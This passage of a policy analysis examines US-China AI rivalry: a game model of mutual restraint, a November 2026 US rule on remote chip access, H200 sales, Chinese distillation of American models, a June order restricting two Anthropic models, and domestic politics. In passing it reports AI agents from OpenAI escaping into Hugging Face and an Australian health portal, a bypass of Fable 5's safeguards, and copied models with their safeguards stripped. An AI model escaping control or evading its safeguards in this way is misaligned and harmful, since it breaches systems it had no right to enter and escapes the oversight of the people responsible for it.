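Subtracting the second from the first leaves hp − 1, so restraint is worth choosing if

p > 1/h

When the harm h is 2, a country will restrain itself only if it believes its rival is more likely than not to do the same, while at h = 4 any chance above 25% is enough. But even a large harm does not guarantee restraint, because if each country is certain the other will race, both will race. With h = 4, each then ends up with −2.

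The harm h can also be a risk, weighted by its probability. An official who sees a 10% chance of losing 40 points in a disaster should put h at 4. A colleague who sees a 5% chance should put it at 2, and would need to be twice as confident in the other government. The two governments may disagree in the same way. If Washington put h at 4 and Beijing put it at 1.25, Washington would need to be 25% confident in Beijing, but Beijing would need to be 80% confident in Washington.

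The model leaves out that governments can restrain some kinds of work while racing on others, and that they don't fully control their companies. Governments also deal with each other for years, so a country that cheats can expect retaliation. This makes restraint easier than the model predicts, provided each side has some way to detect cheating.

The prize for winning may also be larger than in the table. If a lone racer got 5 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 1/(h − 1). Restraint would then never be the better choice with h = 2, and would need more than 33% confidence with h = 4. A close race could make the prize larger in this way. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

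In the game, agreement fails if officials think the harm is small or don't expect the other side to hold back. Most real-world obstacles worsen one of these two problems.

| Obstacle | What it lowers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that an American lead keeps people safe | Perceived harm | Racing looks like a form of defence |
| Doubt that AI could escape human control | Perceived harm | A serious accident seems unlikely |
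| US chip controls | China's trust | Washington seems determined to win whatever it signs |
| Copying of American models | US trust | Chinese companies seem willing to get round rules |
| Reversals of US policy | China's trust | The next president may drop a promise |
| Secret military and company work | Trust on both sides | Neither can see whether the other is holding back |

### The November chip rule

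The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to limit these rentals.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives a company based in China access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Developers use thousands of chips to train a frontier model, so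 the rule applies to frontier training but not to small customers.

The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre has already installed, and operators that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because Commerce thinks smugglers are likely to divert them from those countries. The rule is not a complete ban, because BIS will review applications case by case (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

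Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China could therefore lose up to about two-fifths of that power if enforcement were perfect and it found no replacement, but neither is likely. The day after the announcement, shares in two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt the developers and bring Chinese chipmakers more customers.

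The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had told companies that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would let it control remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS once thought it needed a new law. A data-centre operator could make the same argument in court.

Beijing objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the commerce ministry asked for talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The timing made the rule look worse, because it took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Shenzhen. But the rule may have been partly a bargaining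 tactic, since *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings.

### The H200, which both governments have held back

Washington has been more flexible about the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is two generations behind the company's best. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider each application instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips and that China receive no more than half as many as American customers.

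Sales started slowly. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Nvidia had not yet shipped any, according to Telegraph India's *White House accuses China of large-scale theft of US AI intellectual property*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped these shipments. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that she gave no reason.

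Beijing had been restricting the same chips because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. A stock that large suggests that Beijing's import limits were a bigger obstacle than weak Chinese demand, although Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China. The limits also weaken the claim that Washington alone keeps American chips out of China, though Washington still bans the chips Chinese developers want most, Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin series.

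### Whether Chinese companies copy American models

The dispute over copying is about distillation, in which a developer puts thousands of questions to a strong model and trains a smaller one on the best answers. The smaller model gains some of the stronger model's skills for much less money, but cannot match all of them.

Chinese researchers have openly described distilling US models. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages and using them to improve an Alibaba model. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents in a Reuters review, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

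On 23 April 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that organisations based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American AI models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* that he also accused them of stripping out safeguards.

On 8 September the NSA, the main US electronic intelligence agency, published an advisory with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. According to CyberScoop, the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, and said distillation formed "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

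China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry promised to retaliate if Washington used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Chinese regulators had been more accommodating at private meetings in Chengdu in July, where they told US Commerce Department officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment.

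The documents show that distillation is widespread, but without the companies' training records, outsiders can't determine how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

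Copying a model can also spread a dangerous ability without the original developer's safeguards, as Anthropic has argued. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its imitators, but the danger exists regardless of who owns the model's answers. The two governments could discuss this danger separately from the question of theft.

### The order to shut foreigners out of two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality straight away, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

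A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the public explanation comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials appeared to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have the model find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

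The order applied to British and Japanese users as much as to Chinese ones, so it is poor evidence of a campaign against China. It shows that some American officials take the harm seriously enough to interrupt a major company's business within hours. But they responded to a safety concern by restricting access by nationality, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the US government would do so again. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI was asked to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

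### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because they measure different things.

| What they compare | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models, April 2026 | China about 8 months behind | CAISI, the US testing center |
| The same | China 3 to 6 months behind | DeepSeek |
| Each country's own AI chips | China "probably many years behind" | Bessent, who gave no method |
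| Computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers | US about 75%, China about 15% | The UN scientific panel |

These figures are compatible. A country with much weaker chips can be only months behind in models if its developers use imported or rented chips, copy some answers and work efficiently. The November rule tests part of this explanation, because the gap in models should grow if rented American chips were essential. Bessent's remark about chips, which The Straits Times reported, is the weakest of the four because he was defending his government's policy.

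The strongest practical objection to one-sided restraint is that an eight-month lead would disappear if only American companies paused for eight months and Chinese companies carried on at the same speed. However, if distillation is the main reason the gap is so small, Chinese companies would probably slow down during a pause, because they would have no newer American models to copy. Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, a short pause would be much less risky than his wish for a permanent lead implies.

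### A lead as protection

Bessent argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. The best evidence for this comes from cybersecurity, where companies that are first to get a model like Mythos can repair the flaws it finds before attackers have anything as good. Even the weaker Kimi K3 helped with simulated attacks in July's tests. A lead also has the great advantage of not depending on China to keep its promises.

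But in both of the known accidents of 2026, the agents came from OpenAI. A lead over China did not keep them out of Hugging Face or an Australian health portal, and a company rushing to stay ahead may be less careful. The time a lead provides is useful only if people repair their systems, and a small hospital may not manage that in eight months. In the game, a lead can reduce the part of h that comes from foreign attackers but not the part that comes from accidents at home, so an official who counts only foreign attackers will underestimate h.

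### What each side suspects

Sceptics in Washington fear that Beijing will use the talks to slow American companies or win access to chips. They have some grounds. Xi asked for looser chip controls in September, China's official safety framework counts export controls as a risk, and American officials say Beijing broke its 2015 promise on commercial hacking. The Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule closed loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

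So far, though, China has not obtained any chips through the talks. Washington tightened its controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Xi went ahead with the meeting and repeated his call for human control of AI. The SI Dialogue does not oblige any American company to slow down. A sceptic could answer that Beijing is waiting until Washington values the dialogue to demand more. That possibility is another reason to keep chips out of any safety agreement.

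The Chinese side suspects that American talk of safety is really about containment. Chinese officials publicly complain about chip controls rather than safety rules as such, and Beijing has detailed safety rules of its own. But Washington cites national security to justify the chip rule, the June order and the campaign against distillation, and national security is also one of its reasons for discussing AI safety. Bessent leads the dialogue, and his department helped direct the November rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called American policy "technological containment" and blamed domestic politics and rivalry between departments.

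This suspicion is more justified for some rules than for others. A freeze on new models would preserve the American lead, so China has good reason to be wary of one. A duty to report escaped agents would burden American laboratories at least as much as Chinese ones, because the agents that have escaped so far were American. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing held many of the chips at the border, which doesn't fit a simple story of American containment.

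### The case for a limited agreement

People in both countries think the shared danger justifies a few agreements even if the race continues. Even McGuire, who expects little else from the talks, believes dialogue could help each government understand the risks. Paul Triolo expects an incident channel to remain useful when relations are tense. Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries, as major AI powers, should cooperate more, even while rejecting the American accusations about distillation in September.

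Their best argument is that such agreements require governments to give up so little. A government that warns the other about an escaped agent can keep building stronger models, so it doesn't need to believe the other side is holding back. The condition p > 1/h applies only to promises that would slow a country down. Even a government that fully expects its rival to race can gain from learning quickly that an intrusion was an accident.

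A hotline can still be worth agreeing to, even though such agreements leave most of the danger in place and could make people complacent if politicians presented a hotline as a solution. Those limitations are reasons to seek further agreements as well. A record of prompt and honest warnings might also raise each side's estimate of p, which would need to be higher for a harder agreement.

### Trade and Taiwan

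Chips and minerals were already part of a wider, tacit bargain, described by The Business Times, in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals to the United States. Both sides now feel cheated. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained to He Lifeng in a video call in early November that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. After the chip rule, the Chinese foreign ministry said Washington had gone against what the leaders agreed.

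The two disputes could reach a crisis at the same time. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and BIS is taking public comments on its chip rule until the 19th of that month. Chinese negotiators could threaten to restrict mineral exports unless BIS softens the final rule. Suspending the AI dialogue would be convenient for either side because no company would lose sales.

Such links can also help cooperation. A government that broke a promise on AI might lose tariff cuts or mineral supplies, so it has more reason to keep its word than it would if AI were the only issue. But the same links let a quarrel over magnets reduce trust in an AI agreement that both sides have kept. Keeping the incident channel out of trade bargaining would protect it from such quarrels, but would also weaken the penalty for breaking its terms.

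Disputes over Taiwan could also make agreement harder. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to do "the right thing" on the island, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026). Beijing has suspended climate and arms control talks over Taiwan before, and it could do the same to the AI dialogue after another American arms sale. A blockade or war would also threaten the supply of AI chips, because Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced ones. Each government would then want to secure computing power for its own forces and would see restraint as much more dangerous.

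### Changes of government and Congress

A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American promise has to consider the next president too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official sees an 80% chance that Trump will keep a promise and a 50% chance that his successor will then keep it. The chance that both keep it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. In the game, that would be enough for restraint with h = 4 but not with h = 2.

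Recent American policy gives the official little reassurance. The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump replaced Biden. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and model weights. By May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Policy on the H200 has changed even within a single presidency.

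Congress makes it harder for any president to relax chip controls. Moolenaar, a Republican, welcomed the November rule, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If this Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends the following January, the next Congress will have to start again. If a court struck down the rule, Congress would probably face more pressure to pass a law.

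Domestic politics adds to that pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied against chip controls, and a domestic controversy can lead Washington to tighten them. Beijing may then mistake a response to domestic politics for American strategy, which can quickly upset a diplomatic plan.

The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections that month. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. The result is also unlikely to soften Congress's stance on China, since members of both parties want tighter chip controls. A treaty would bind Trump's successors more firmly than a political statement, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators would ask how anyone could check that China was complying.

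Xi faces no such election, so a Chinese promise is less likely to lapse because of a change of government. But he can reverse a policy without public debate, and foreigners might learn of the reversal only from its effects.
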